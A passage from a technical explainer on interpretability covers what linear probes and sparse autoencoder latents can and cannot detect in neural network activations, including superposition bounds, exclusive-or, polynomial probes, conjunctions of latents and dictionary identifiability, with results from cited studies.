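When n is no greater than D, the sum includes every term and comes to 2ⁿ, so the classifier can fit every possible labelling. A probe on activation vectors of length 4,096 has 4,097 weights. Given 2,000 labelled texts, it can fit the labels perfectly even if they were assigned by coin toss. It can also fit exclusive-or labels, because the texts differ in many other ways, which usually puts their vectors in general position. With twice as many points as weights, a linear classifier can still fit half of all labellings, and Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear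 Threshold Units*, proposed this number of points as its natural capacity.

The restriction therefore shows only on new data. Cover calls a new point ambiguous if one boundary that fits the training data puts it on the "yes" side and another puts it on the "no" side. With no more examples than dimensions, every new point is ambiguous, so the learner is no better off than Mitchell's learner with an unrestricted language. Even with ten examples per dimension, about 11% of new points are still ambiguous by Cover's formula when the space has many dimensions.

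Real probes do better than this with far fewer examples. Cover's calculation treats all the labellings that a linear classifier can fit as equally likely. In practice, it helps that real categories tend to form clumps and that training methods tend to put the boundary in the middle of the gap between them, but Cover set both aside. A penalty on large weights also favours some boundaries over others. So the result of training a probe on a few hundred texts depends heavily on which boundaries the training method favours, and the probe's training accuracy is no evidence that its description language contains the concept.

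### Linearly encoded but not linearly readable

The concepts so far have had independent directions. Under superposition they do not, and a probe can then fail on a single concept, even without an exclusive-or. In the triangle of directions from the first section, an input with concept 1 at half strength and concept 2 at full strength has the activation vector (0, 0.87). Replacing concept 2 with concept 3 gives (0, −0.87). The midpoint of these two vectors is (0, 0), the vector of an empty input. A half-space that contains two points also contains their midpoint, so any probe that detects concept 1 in both inputs must also report it in the empty one. A method that explains each vector using at most two of the directions, each in a positive amount, classifies all three inputs correctly.

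The number of dimensions a network needs to avoid such failures depends on the reading method. Suppose it stores m concepts in d dimensions, with at most k of them active in any input. With a suitable nonlinear method, d proportional to k log(m/k) is enough. One such method, basis pursuit, selects the combination of concept strengths with the smallest total strength among those that would produce the activation vector. For linear reading, *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that d must grow at least as fast as (k²/log k) × log(m/k), and that d proportional to k² log m is enough.

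The k² requirement comes from interference between active concepts. A probe for one concept also picks up a little of every other active concept, in proportion to the overlap between the probe's weights and that concept's direction. In the worst case, the contributions from all k active concepts have the same sign, so each overlap has to be smaller than about 1/k to keep their sum below a fixed error. Random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, so d has to be at least of order k².

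No arrangement of directions can avoid this. The proof puts the overlap of every probe with every concept's direction into a matrix, whose off-diagonal entries can all be small only if d is large. If d is too small, every sufficiently large set of concepts therefore contains a pair that interfere. Turán's theorem on graphs then implies that some probe interferes with at least 2k concepts, at least k of which shift its score the same way. An input with those k concepts produces a false reading. A version of the result covers probes that only have to answer "yes" or "no". Applying an increasing function to the score makes no difference, because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged.

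Barin-Pacela and colleagues give an example with a million concepts (m), 100 of them active at once (k). Using natural logarithms, k log(m/k), the requirement for the nonlinear method, is about 920, and (k²/log k) × log(m/k), the requirement for the linear one, is about 20,000. By this estimate, an activation vector of length 4,096 is long enough for the nonlinear method but far too short for the linear one. Both figures omit the constants in the formulas, so they show how differently the two requirements grow but are not actual thresholds. The simple random construction that proves linear reading possible would need about two million dimensions here, with its constants included and an allowed error of one half.

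These bounds also require success on every combination of 100 concepts. Shi and colleagues point out that the obstacle is the number of concepts active at once, and that if k stays fixed, the number of linearly readable concepts can still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) instead requires a high probability of success on a given set of active concepts with random directions. The overlaps then partly cancel, so k log m dimensions are enough, again up to a constant factor.

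A single probe can be accurate on typical inputs and still fail on unusual ones. In 4,096 dimensions, with 100 concepts active at strength 1 and random directions, the interference in the probe's reading has a standard deviation of √(100/4,096), or about 0.16. With a threshold of 0.7, the probe detects about 97% of the inputs that have the concept and gives a false positive on about four in a million of the others. About 96% of its detections are therefore correct, even for a concept that occurs in one input in 10,000. But an input made up of the 100 concepts that overlap most with the probe would give a reading of about 6 without containing the concept.

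Real inputs probably fall between these cases. Related concepts such as "Christmas" and "December" occur together and can have similar directions, which helps a probe on ordinary text, as Vompa notes. The same similarity could mislead the probe on an unusual combination such as "Christmas in July". Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested for this kind of failure on synthetic data by leaving some combinations of concepts out of the training set. Linear probes were right on 83% of these combinations. A method that learned a dictionary and then searched for the best sparse combination for each input reached 92% with up to 500 concepts, but with more concepts it learned worse dictionaries and did worse than the probes. Given the true dictionary, the search was right about 97% of the time at every number of concepts tested, so the inputs contained the necessary information.

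### What trained networks do

Networks can also store concepts in ways that do not fit the linear representation hypothesis. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences Using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) reported an early example. They trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to repeat the sequence afterwards. The smallest networks stored the item at each position using a different order of magnitude, not a different direction. The researchers called these "onion" representations because the items lie in layers of different sizes.

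A one-dimensional case shows why a linear probe cannot read the inner layers. Suppose two items, each +1 or −1, are stored as a single number: the first plus a tenth of the second. The four possible sequences give −1.1, −0.9, 0.9 and 1.1. A boundary at zero separates the two values of the first item. The second item alternates between −1 and +1 along the line, so no single boundary can separate its values. Recovering it requires finding the first item, subtracting it and reading the remainder. The larger networks in the study did have linear representations, so onion representations may be mainly a solution for networks with limited space, but they are still a counterexample to the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis.

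Exclusive-or is less of an obstacle in language models than the proof suggests. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, proposed that if a language model represents two concepts linearly, a linear probe will also be able to read their exclusive-or, even when the model has no obvious use for it. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, a post from January 2024, reports experiments meant to refute this claim, but concludes that Shah was right.

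This doesn't contradict the proof, which assumes that each concept adds the same thing to the activation vector whatever else is present. That assumption is only roughly true, because a network's layers are not linear. In a comment on the post, one reader suggests that neurons involved in two concepts respond less to one when the other has already activated them, and that exclusive-ors arise as a by-product. Suppose that a space stores p, q and a third number g, which is 0 if neither concept is present, 1 if one is and 1.6 if both are. A linear probe can then read the exclusive-or as 5g − 4p − 4q, which is 1 when only one concept is present and 0 otherwise. But the signal is weak, because it depends entirely on the gap between 1.6 and 2, the value g would have if the two effects simply added. A modest amount of noise could hide it while p and q remained easy to read.

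This kind of accident is more plausible than the network having learned to store exclusive-ors. The post points out that twenty concepts have more than a million such combinations, counting those of three or more concepts, and no network could have a separate direction for each. A probe may well be able to read some of them even if the network uses none.

A linear probe always chooses from the same half-spaces of activation space, but which inputs fall in each one depends on what the network has already computed. A network that computes "p and q" and stores the result in its own direction has in effect added a term to the probe's vocabulary, much as Utgoff and Mitchell's program added "odd integer". The probe can then express exclusive-or as p + q − 2 × (p and q), which is linear in these three terms. An extra term can also let the probe learn the wrong rule. If no text in the training data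 is French, "true" and "exactly one of true and French" give the same labels, but a probe that learned the second rule would mislabel every French text.

### Linear and nonlinear probes compared

Training a more flexible probe on the same vectors can show what a linear probe has missed. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, argue that the natural next step is a polynomial. Two networks that always give the same output can have final-layer activation vectors that differ by a linear change of coordinates and a shift. A concept that is readable in one network should be readable in the other, so such changes should leave the family of probes as a whole the same. Lee and Kondor prove that the only families with this property and a limited number of coefficients are the polynomials up to some fixed degree, assuming that adding or rescaling probes in a family gives another probe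 in that family. Linear probes have degree 1. Degree 2 adds products of pairs of numbers, including the product of p and q that exclusive-or needs. The argument is exact only for the final layer.

The first experiment tested whether probes could tell if two yes-or-no concepts, placed at random in a 64-dimensional space, had the same value (the opposite of exclusive-or). Linear probes scored 0.501 in balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on "yes" and "no" cases), and quadratic probes scored 1.000. Some of the linear probes' failure comes from training. A linear probe can classify three of the four combinations of values correctly, which would give 0.75, but logistic regression on balanced data of this kind minimizes its loss by setting all its weights to zero. Results were similar for more complicated patterns on a circle. For every N from 2 to 8, there was a task on which polynomial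 probes of degree N − 1 did no better than chance, while those of degree N were at least 98.5% accurate.

Their test with language models used subject–verb agreement in Pythia, a family of small open models. They trained 30 linear probes for grammatical properties and applied each one to a subject and a verb, which gave 60 scores per pair. Another classifier then used these scores to predict whether the two words agreed in number. A pair counts as matching when both words are singular or both are plural, so the label is again the opposite of an exclusive-or. The table gives AUROC, the probability that a matching pair scores higher than a non-matching one. Chance is 0.5. The "one product" classifier is a quadratic with a single product of two weighted sums, plus a linear part.

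| Pythia model | Linear | Full quadratic | One product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 |
| 160 million | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 |
| 410 million | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 |

The full quadratic classifier includes the "one product" classifier as a special case but did worse because it overfitted. With 60 scores as input, the full quadratic has 1,891 coefficients, while the "one product" classifier has fewer than 200. On a vector of length 4,096, a full quadratic would have about 8.4 million. Classifiers that worked directly on the activation vectors, without the 30 probes, scored 20 to 32 points below the "one product" classifier, so much of its success came from starting with the right named properties.

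This is strong evidence that linear classifiers cannot combine concepts in this way, but it is little evidence of how Pythia represents agreement. Lee and Kondor took the subject and the verb from different sentences, so the model never processed them together and had no agreement to represent. A second test, closer to a practical need, concerned cases in which a chatbot either complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. A linear classifier reached 0.906 using one score for the risk of the request and one for refusal, and the "one product" version reached 0.976 using the same two scores.

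The gaps are usually much smaller for ordinary labels. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) compared linear probes with small neural networks on a word's dictionary form and its grammatical inflection. It measured selectivity, which is a probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on arbitrary ones. In English, the small networks' advantage in selectivity was close to zero or negative in most models and layers. In Chinese, German, French and Russian, it was mostly negative for inflection. Turkish was the exception, where the advantage was positive in several model families, especially for dictionary forms.

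*How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) found that nonlinear probes for direction and orientation were more accurate overall than linear ones but led to the same conclusions: the same model did best, and accuracy rose until layer 20 and then fell. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) used probes to find directions for steering the style of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Linear and nonlinear probes worked about equally well for four of the five styles. For the fifth, answering in Chinese, the nonlinear probe was about 50% better at strengthening the style. Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared their dictionary method with linear probes on eight text-classification tasks in Gemma-2-2B. The dictionary method averaged 95.8% and the linear probes 95.6%.

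There is good reason to expect small gaps between linear and nonlinear probes. Each layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's output, so a concept that later layers need is more useful in linearly readable form. But researchers also tend to test simple properties with familiar names, and benchmarks rarely include labels such as "French recipe or German poem". The comparisons therefore support using linear probes for properties like those tested, but are poor evidence that nonlinear concepts are rare.

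### When a linear probe fails

A failed linear probe shows only that training found no half-space at this layer that picks out these labels on new inputs of this kind. One may still exist, because too few examples or a badly chosen penalty can keep training from finding it. But if the inputs with the concept and the inputs without it have the same average activation vector, no half-space can separate them. A probe that was positive on every input with the concept and on none without it would have to give the two averages different scores.

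If a nonlinear probe succeeds on the same new inputs, the activations contain enough information to work out the label. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) would take a large gap in performance between linear and nonlinear probes as a sign of a nonlinear representation, which is a reasonable first guess, but the nonlinear probe may have computed the label itself. A quadratic probe can compute "French recipe or German poem" from "French", "German", "recipe" and "poem", whether or not the network ever combines them. In Lee and Kondor's agreement test, the probe clearly computed something that the network had not.

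If both a linear and a quadratic probe fail, the information is more likely to be absent from that layer. But a quadratic probe can't express the parity of three independent concepts, because that requires a product of all three. The researcher may also have chosen the wrong labels, as happened with "black" and "white" in the Othello network. When a label combines several simpler concepts, a linear probe's failure is hardly any evidence that the network lacks the labelled concept.

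## Which regions of activation space a dictionary feature can pick out

Each latent in a sparse autoencoder scores an activation vector with a weighted sum, as a linear probe does. Unlike a probe, a latent has no labels to learn from, and in some designs it competes with other latents to be active. For an activation vector x, the score of latent i is

sᵢ = wᵢ · x + bᵢ

where wᵢ is the latent's list of weights and bᵢ is its offset. An activation rule turns the scores into activations a₁ to a_m, most of which are zero. The autoencoder then rebuilds the vector as

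x̂ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a_m d_m + c

where d₁ to d_m are the dictionary directions and c is a constant vector. The part that computes the activations is the encoder, and the list of activations is the code. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together.

Three activation rules are common. ReLU keeps the positive scores and sets the others to zero. JumpReLU keeps only scores above a positive threshold learned for each latent. Top-K keeps the k highest scores, provided they are positive.

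| Rule | Activations for scores of 3, 1, 0.2 and −1 |
|---|---|
| ReLU | 3, 1, 0.2, 0 |
| JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 | 3, 1, 0, 0 |
| Top-K with k = 1 | 3, 0, 0, 0 |

A ReLU autoencoder learns by minimising the following loss over its training vectors:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + a_m)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and λ sets the weight of the total activation relative to it. JumpReLU autoencoders usually penalise the number of active latents instead. Top-K autoencoders need no penalty because k limits that number. The penalties are preferences, since they raise the loss but still allow any number of latents to be active, whereas the limit k is a restriction.

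### How the activation rule shapes a latent's region

In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) use the activation rule to work out which concepts a single latent can isolate. They first show that the rules are projections, which replace the list of scores with the nearest list in some allowed set. ReLU allows only lists without negative numbers, so it replaces (3, 1, 0.2, −1) with (3, 1, 0.2, 0). Top-K also requires that the list have at most k non-zero entries. JumpReLU combines two projections. One applies ReLU to the scores minus the threshold, and the other is an on–off switch that adds the threshold back for every latent whose score exceeded it.

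The allowed set determines where in activation space each latent is active. ReLU treats each score separately, so a latent is active in the half-space where its own score is positive. JumpReLU only moves the half-space's boundary. A single latent of either kind therefore has the same description language as a linear probe and cannot express exclusive-or.

Under Top-K, a latent's region also depends on the other latents' scores. If three latents without offsets have weights pointing 120 degrees apart in a plane, and k is 1, each latent is active in the 120-degree wedge where its score is highest. Doubling an activation vector's length doubles all the scores without changing their order, so the same latent stays active. In more dimensions, the wedges become pyramids whose tips meet at one point. Hindupur and colleagues conclude that Top-K latents suit concepts that differ in direction. They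 would not suit the "onion" representations of the previous section, which store items at different magnitudes.

Offsets make more shapes possible. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, three latents have the scores 1, x + 2 and −x + 2, and k is 2. At x = 0 the scores are 1, 2 and 2, so the first latent is inactive. At x = 2 they are 1, 4 and 0, and at x = −2 they are 1, 0 and 4, so the first latent is active at both points. The region where it is active has two separate pieces, so it cannot be a half-space.

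This is enough to express a concept that no linear probe can. Suppose p and q are again each 1 or 0, and x = 2(p + q − 1). Then x is −2 when neither is present, 0 when one is and 2 when both are, so the first latent is active exactly when p and q have the same value. With k = 1 and rival scores of x and −x, it would be active only when exactly one of them is present, which is exclusive-or. The first latent's own score is the same for every input, so only the rivals' scores determine when it is active, and a person who examined only its weights would learn nothing about what activates it.

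### Tests on clusters

Hindupur and colleagues designed another autoencoder, SpaDE (Sparsemax Distance Encoder), to show that a different encoder can isolate different concepts. Each SpaDE latent has a prototype, a point in activation space. The latent's score is minus the squared distance from the input to the prototype, times a learned multiplier. The activations are the list of non-negative numbers adding up to 1 that is closest to the list of scores. For example, if the squared distances to three prototypes are 0.2, 0.6 and 3 and the multiplier is 1, the activations are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Each latent is active in a neighbourhood of its prototype, and the number of active latents can vary from input to input.

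The comparison of the four designs used six round clusters of points in a plane, each standing for a concept. The clusters lay 60 degrees apart around the origin, alternately at distances of 1 and 3. A straight line can separate any one outer cluster from the rest. The inner clusters lie inside the triangle that the outer ones form, so no line can separate one of them from all the others.

The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had an F1 score of 1 on an outer cluster but never exceeded about 0.5 on an inner cluster, at any level of sparsity. SpaDE's best latents scored 1 on both. Top-K did about equally well on the two clusters, but its best latents were mediocre on average, and the regions its latents picked out did not fit the inner cluster well.

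The half-space restriction explains why ReLU scored below 1 on the inner cluster, but not fully why its limit was 0.5. A half-space that faces straight out towards an inner cluster also contains the outer clusters on either side of it, so its precision is one third, its recall is 1 and its F1 score is 0.5. Tilting the boundary would exclude one of those neighbours and raise the score to 0.67. The language therefore contained a better description than any that training found, though still not a good one.

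The reconstruction error would not have shown any of this, because it was mostly similar across the four designs. Top-K had the lowest error when it could use many latents, because it then used two of them as axes for the whole plane. These axes reconstructed the points very well but did not pick out clusters.

Hindupur and colleagues also tested how many latents a concept needs, using five clusters in a 128-dimensional space. The clusters had the same total variance, but their points varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions respectively. Top-K used the same number of latents for every cluster, and brought the error below 20% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension. A k large enough for the 126-dimensional cluster is therefore larger than the 6-dimensional cluster needs. The other designs used more latents for clusters with more dimensions, and at one setting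 the number SpaDE used almost exactly matched each cluster's dimension.

Results on trained networks were similar. Hindupur and colleagues trained small language models on sentences from an artificial grammar, then looked for latents that matched parts of speech. SpaDE's best latents had F1 scores of 1, while those of ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower and needed a different sparsity for each part of speech. The comparison favoured the older designs, because the researchers chose the best settings for each of them afterwards but kept SpaDE's settings from the cluster experiments. They also tested dictionaries of 200 latents on DINOv2, an image model from Meta, using pictures from ten classes. SpaDE's latents matched every class best and scored 1 on four, including tench (a fish) and French horn.

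These experiments are good evidence that the encoder's form affects which concepts a latent can isolate, but weaker evidence for SpaDE as a general tool, because all the concepts were mutually exclusive, as parts of speech and image classes mostly are. Concepts such as "French" and "recipe" can occur together. Suppose that "French", "recipe" and "poem" add perpendicular directions of length 1 to the activation vector. A French recipe is then at a distance of 1 from an English recipe but 1.41 from a French poem. A latent that responds to the neighbourhood of one point could easily group the two recipes, whereas a half-space can isolate "French" exactly. Hindupur and colleagues do not claim that SpaDE is best everywhere, and they warn that it can divide a concept too finely, as it did in the plane when it split one of the six clusters in two.

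### What several latents can isolate together

A person reading a dictionary can use several latents together. An input might have a concept when latents 12, 80 and 305 are all active, even if each also responds to other things. Zhang and colleagues prove exactly when such a conjunction of ReLU latents can isolate a concept. The result depends on the concept's convex hull, which is the set of its points and all their weighted averages. For three points in a plane, the hull is the triangle with those points as corners.

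Write C for the set of activation vectors that have the concept, N for those that lack it, and conv for the convex hull. A single latent can isolate C if and only if

conv(C) ∩ cl(conv(N)) = ∅

and a conjunction of finitely many latents can do so if and only if

conv(C) ∩ cl(N) = ∅

Here ∩ means the overlap of two sets, ∅ is the empty set, and cl adds a set's boundary points, which makes no difference for finitely many vectors. So one latent is enough when the two hulls do not touch. A conjunction only needs the concept's hull to contain no outside points.

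One half of the proof uses a fact from the previous section, that a half-space containing two points also contains every point between them. The same is true of any overlap of half-spaces, so a conjunction that covers the whole concept also covers its hull, including any outside points in it. For the other half, suppose no outside point is in the hull. Then a flat boundary can separate each outside point from the whole hull. If we make one latent for each outside point and require all the latents to be active, exactly the concept remains. If there are infinitely many outside points, a finite number of these latents still excludes them all, provided that the concepts are finite in number, bounded and include their own boundaries.

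Exclusive-or passes this test. One latent is not enough, because the line between "only p" and "only q" crosses the line between "neither" and "both". But the points "neither" and "both" are not themselves on the line between "only p" and "only q", so two latents can isolate the concept together. One is active when p + q − 0.5 > 0 and the other when 1.5 − p − q > 0.

If yes-or-no concepts have independent directions, conjunctions of ReLU latents can express any group of their combinations. The combinations form the corners of a cube, and no corner lies in the convex hull of the others, so a single latent can exclude any one of them. With three concepts, conjunctions can express all 256 groups, while single half-spaces can express only 104. Parity for three concepts takes four latents, each excluding one of the odd combinations.

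Picking out the inputs where an even number of ten concepts are present takes 512 latents, one for each odd combination, because no half-space can exclude two odd combinations while keeping all the even ones. (Any two odd combinations have the same sum as some pair of even ones.) All 512 latents would have to be active on every even input. A sparsity penalty strongly discourages such a code, and a Top-K autoencoder with k below 512 cannot produce it. ReLU conjunctions can therefore express parity, but in practice the preference for sparse codes would exclude it.

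Some simple concepts fail the test. If concepts vary in strength, an input with p and q both at half strength lies midway between "only p" and "only q" at full strength, so no conjunction can isolate "exactly one of p and q". The interference example from the previous section also fails, because an empty input lies midway between two inputs that have the concept. No conjunction can isolate one of Fisher and Langley's rings if the hole contains points that don't belong to the ring, so ReLU latents share this limit with the conceptual clustering programs of the 1980s.

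A conjunctive clustering program such as CLUSTER/2 can describe a group exactly only if the smallest conjunction that covers the group covers no other objects. The theorem has the same requirement, with the convex hull in place of the smallest conjunction. The even objects in the parity example meet the theorem's requirement but not CLUSTER/2's, because their hull contains no odd objects. The main difference is that CLUSTER/2 combined tests on attributes that a person had supplied, while an autoencoder learns its own tests, each of which can depend on every dimension at once.

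Zhang and colleagues also consider a stricter standard that penalises a description for covering empty space, much as Michalski's sparseness criterion did. Under this standard, conjunctions can approximate a concept arbitrarily closely only if the concept is convex, apart from parts with zero probability. The number of latents needed can be very large. For a smoothly rounded concept in r dimensions, the bound on the error shrinks in proportion to m^(−2/(r−1)), where m is the number of latents in the conjunction. Halving the bound takes about 2.8 times as many latents in four dimensions and about 180 times as many in sixteen.

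### Conjunctions in trained dictionaries

The theorems concern the best latents that could exist. To see how trained latents compare, Zhang and colleagues ranked the latents in each dictionary by F1 score for a concept, then required the top two to be active together, then the top three, and so on. One concept was a cluster in the plane surrounded by other clusters. The others were image classes and the star ratings of Yelp reviews, with each sentence labelled with its review's rating. The activation vectors came from DINOv3, an image model, for the images and from an OpenAI text-embedding model for the sentences. The table gives some of the results.

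| Concept | Autoencoder | F1 with one latent | F1 with several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrounded cluster | ReLU | 0.405 | 0.887 (seven latents) |
| Surrounded cluster | Top-K | 0.441 | 0.958 (three) |
| Images of tench | ReLU | 0.446 | 0.768 (five) |
| Sentences from one-star reviews | ReLU | 0.541 | 0.590 (three) |

As the theorems predict for the surrounded cluster, each latent excludes some of the neighbours, and together the latents exclude most of them. These figures come from the best of ten training runs, so a typical run would probably do worse.

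The tench result has a different explanation. A linear classifier separated tench from the rest with fewer errors than any other image class. A single half-space should therefore do well, yet the best latent in this dictionary scored only 0.446. The additional latents mostly make up for the lack of one good latent. The one-star result is harder to interpret because the labels are unreliable. A sentence such as "we sat by the window" gets the rating of its review, so even an ideal dictionary could not score very high.

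Adding a latent to a conjunction can only remove inputs, and some of those may have the concept. In very sparse dictionaries, F1 usually fell as soon as a second latent was added, because different latents covered different parts of the concept. Joining these latents with "or" would have been more suitable, but the experiment used only "and", so its results probably understate what a reader could recover from a sparse dictionary whose latents each cover part of a concept.

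Across all settings, 13 of the 15 image and review concepts had their best ReLU score with more than one latent. But when Zhang and colleagues compared both designs, 12 of the 15 had their best score with a single Top-K latent. This fits the earlier point about rivals, since many other latents can help set the boundaries of the region where one Top-K latent is active. Top-K latents are therefore easier to list as concepts, although the rule behind each one may be no simpler than a conjunction of several ReLU latents.

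A larger dictionary gives more conjunctions to choose from. With 16,384 latents, there are about 134 million conjunctions of one or two latents, though many pairs are never active together and others pick out nothing useful. A Top-K autoencoder activates at most k latents at a time, so no conjunction of more than k latents can be active, however large the dictionary.

### When the dictionary directions are wrong

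Once training ends, the dictionary is fixed, and so are the regions its latents can pick out. A trained dictionary may lack a good latent for a concept even if the autoencoder's form allows one. Barin-Pacela and colleagues used synthetic data with known true directions to investigate whether such failures come from the encoder or from the dictionary directions.

Each input had a few active concepts with strengths between 0 and 1, which were mixed into a shorter activation vector using random directions. The task was to tell whether the strength of concept 1 was above 0.5. Concept 1 appeared only with partners from the first half of the concept list in the training data, and only with partners from the second half in the test data. An autoencoder or classifier that had learned to use the training partners as a clue would therefore do badly on the test.

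They then took trained autoencoders and replaced the encoder with a search. For each input, the search starts with every activation at zero and repeatedly adjusts them all to reduce the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty. It does not depend on which combinations appeared in training, and the regions where a feature is active need not be half-spaces. They also tried starting the search from the encoder's activations. Neither version recovered the concepts much better than the original encoder, yet the same search had worked at every scale when given the true dictionary, as the previous section described. The main fault was therefore in the learned directions, many of which pointed far from any true concept.

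More data did not solve the problem for sparse autoencoders. It did help the dictionary method from the previous section, which alternates between searching for codes and updating the dictionary. With 100 concepts, 10 active at once in 47 dimensions, that method's recovery score rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 (1 is perfect) by the time it had 1,000 training examples. But with 5,000 concepts it also failed. Its directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones, which corresponds to an angle of roughly 75 degrees.

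These results are compatible with Hindupur and colleagues' finding that the encoder's form made a large difference. In their cluster experiments, six concepts shared 128 latents, so the main obstacle was the shape of the latents' regions rather than their number. Barin-Pacela and colleagues had many overlapping concepts, and computing the code better could not make up for the wrong directions. They also replaced the encoder only after training. Since the encoder and dictionary learn together, a weak encoder may be part of the reason the dictionary is poor.

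A code can still contain information that no single latent expresses. The two Top-K latents that served as axes for the plane are an extreme example, since their activations together give the position of every point. On Gemma-2-2B, Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained probes on the complete code of a Top-K autoencoder with 16,384 latents. The probes averaged 94.6% on the eight text-classification tasks, one point below probes on the original activation vectors. On a smaller model, Pythia-70M, both kinds of probe averaged 92.2%. The codes had kept nearly all the information these tasks needed. But the probes were trained on labels and could combine any number of latents, so their accuracy doesn't show that a person reading the latents one by one would find the concepts.

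### Whether different training runs find the same concepts

Without labels, one of the few checks on a dictionary is to train a second autoencoder on the same data and compare. If the two find different concepts, at least one has missed something. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, explain why even unlimited data may not settle which is right. Suppose an observation is equally likely to be u or v. There could be two equally common concepts, one that always produces u and one that always produces v. Or concept a could be present three quarters of the time, producing u in two thirds of those cases and v in the rest, while concept b is present otherwise and always produces v. Both explanations predict the same data. But after v is observed, only one concept is possible under the first explanation, while a and b are equally likely under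 the second.

We can choose between them only by assuming something about how concepts behave, much as Mitchell's learner needed something besides its examples. In Squires and Ravikumar's framework, the researcher has to state which distributions of concepts are allowed. They suggest that this makes explicit the assumptions that are otherwise implicit in different autoencoders.

Even when the dictionary is known, an input can have more than one code. Take the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with at most two latents active. The vector (1, 1) is the sum of the first two directions, and also 0.25 times the first plus 1.25 times the third. Both codes use two latents and reconstruct the vector perfectly. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that for some dictionaries, any encoder has an alternative that is just as accurate but activates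 different latents on some inputs. Two runs could therefore learn the same dictionary and still encode the same input with different latents.

A standard condition that rules this out is the restricted isometry property. Write Dz for the vector that a code z produces. The condition is that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every code with up to 2k active latents, where δ is less than 1. If two different codes with k active latents each produced the same vector, their difference would have at most 2k non-zero entries and would produce zero, which the condition forbids. Checking every possible set of 2k latents is not feasible for a large dictionary. Nelson and colleagues therefore require the condition only for pairs of active sets that occur in the data.

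They prove that if two autoencoders meet this weaker condition and have low reconstruction error, and the data are varied enough, then their dictionaries and codes are nearly the same, apart from the order and sign of the latents. The data are not varied enough if any two latents always occur together, as "French" and "recipe" did in the first section's example.

Nelson and colleagues then changed the standard Top-K design in three steps. They allowed negative activations, added a penalty that discourages latents with overlapping directions from being active together, and replaced the encoder's single calculation with five successive ones. To compare two runs, they matched latents with similar directions and divided the number of latents active in both runs by the number active in either. The table shows this overlap, where 1 means the runs always activated the same latents. Each row adds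 one change to the design in the row above.

| Design | Synthetic data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K | 0.113 | 0.398 | 0.519 |
| Negative activations allowed | 0.487 | 0.631 | 0.524 |
| Penalty on overlapping directions | 0.487 | 0.526 | 0.585 |
| Five-step encoder | 0.997 | 0.375 | 0.356 |

With 40 latents active per input, an overlap of 0.398 means that two runs of the standard design shared about 23 active latents. On the synthetic data, the five-step encoder solved the problem almost completely, and the two runs' dictionaries became nearly identical. This supports the suspicion that a weak encoder can harm the dictionary during training. Part of the improvement over Top-K, however, came from the synthetic concepts having strengths that could be negative, which a Top-K latent cannot represent.

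On the two real models, the five-step encoder had the lowest reconstruction error of the four designs but also the least agreement between runs. Nelson and colleagues attribute the low agreement to difficulties in training, since the encoder is clearly flexible enough. The theorem gives little assurance here anyway, because it requires a small reconstruction error. On Pythia-160M the average squared error was 0.15 to 0.18 for vectors of length 1, which is large enough to allow quite different dictionaries.

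## Why sparse training can merge, split or absorb concepts

Many different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activation vectors about equally well, so the preference for sparse codes helps determine which one training finds. This preference often favours conjunctions. CLUSTER/2 returned conjunctions because its description language allowed nothing else. A sparse autoencoder can have separate latents for "blue" and "square", but it may instead learn one for "blue square", because a blue square then activates one latent instead of two.

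Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, illustrate this with objects that have one of three colours and one of three shapes. Suppose that the six concepts have perpendicular directions of length 1, and that an object's activation vector is the sum of its colour and its shape. One possible dictionary has a latent for each colour and each shape. A blue square activates two of them at strength 1, for a total activation of 2. Another dictionary has a latent for each combination. The sum of the "blue" and "square" directions has length √2, so a latent that points the same way needs an activation of √2, or about 1.41. (Training usually fixes the length of dictionary directions at 1. Otherwise it could lower the penalty just by lengthening the directions and shrinking the activations.)

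| Dictionary | Latents for 3 colours and 3 shapes | Latents for 100 of each | Active per object | Total activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per colour or shape | 6 | 200 | 2 | 2 |
| One latent per combination | 9 | 10,000 | 1 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries can rebuild every object exactly, and a ReLU encoder can compute either code. They differ only in the sparsity penalty, which is lower for the dictionary of combinations. A penalty on the number of active latents would also be lower for that dictionary. A Top-K autoencoder with k = 2 can use either dictionary equally well in this example, but in real data a combined latent would leave one of the k active latents free to represent something else.

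This holds even if colour and shape are independent. A latent for "blue square" is therefore no evidence that blue and square occur together more often than chance would predict, or that the network treats the combination as a unit.

The number of latents limits how many combinations can have their own. With three colours and three shapes, the combinations need only three more latents than the separate concepts, but with 100 of each, they need 9,800 more. A dictionary of 1,000 latents could use 200 for the separate concepts and the other 800 for combinations. If all combinations are equally common, these 800 cover 8% of objects and lower the average total activation only from 2 to 1.95. If the 800 most common combinations make up half of the data, the average falls to 1.71. Composed latents should therefore appear first for common combinations, and there should be more of them as dictionaries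 grow.

### Splitting in larger dictionaries

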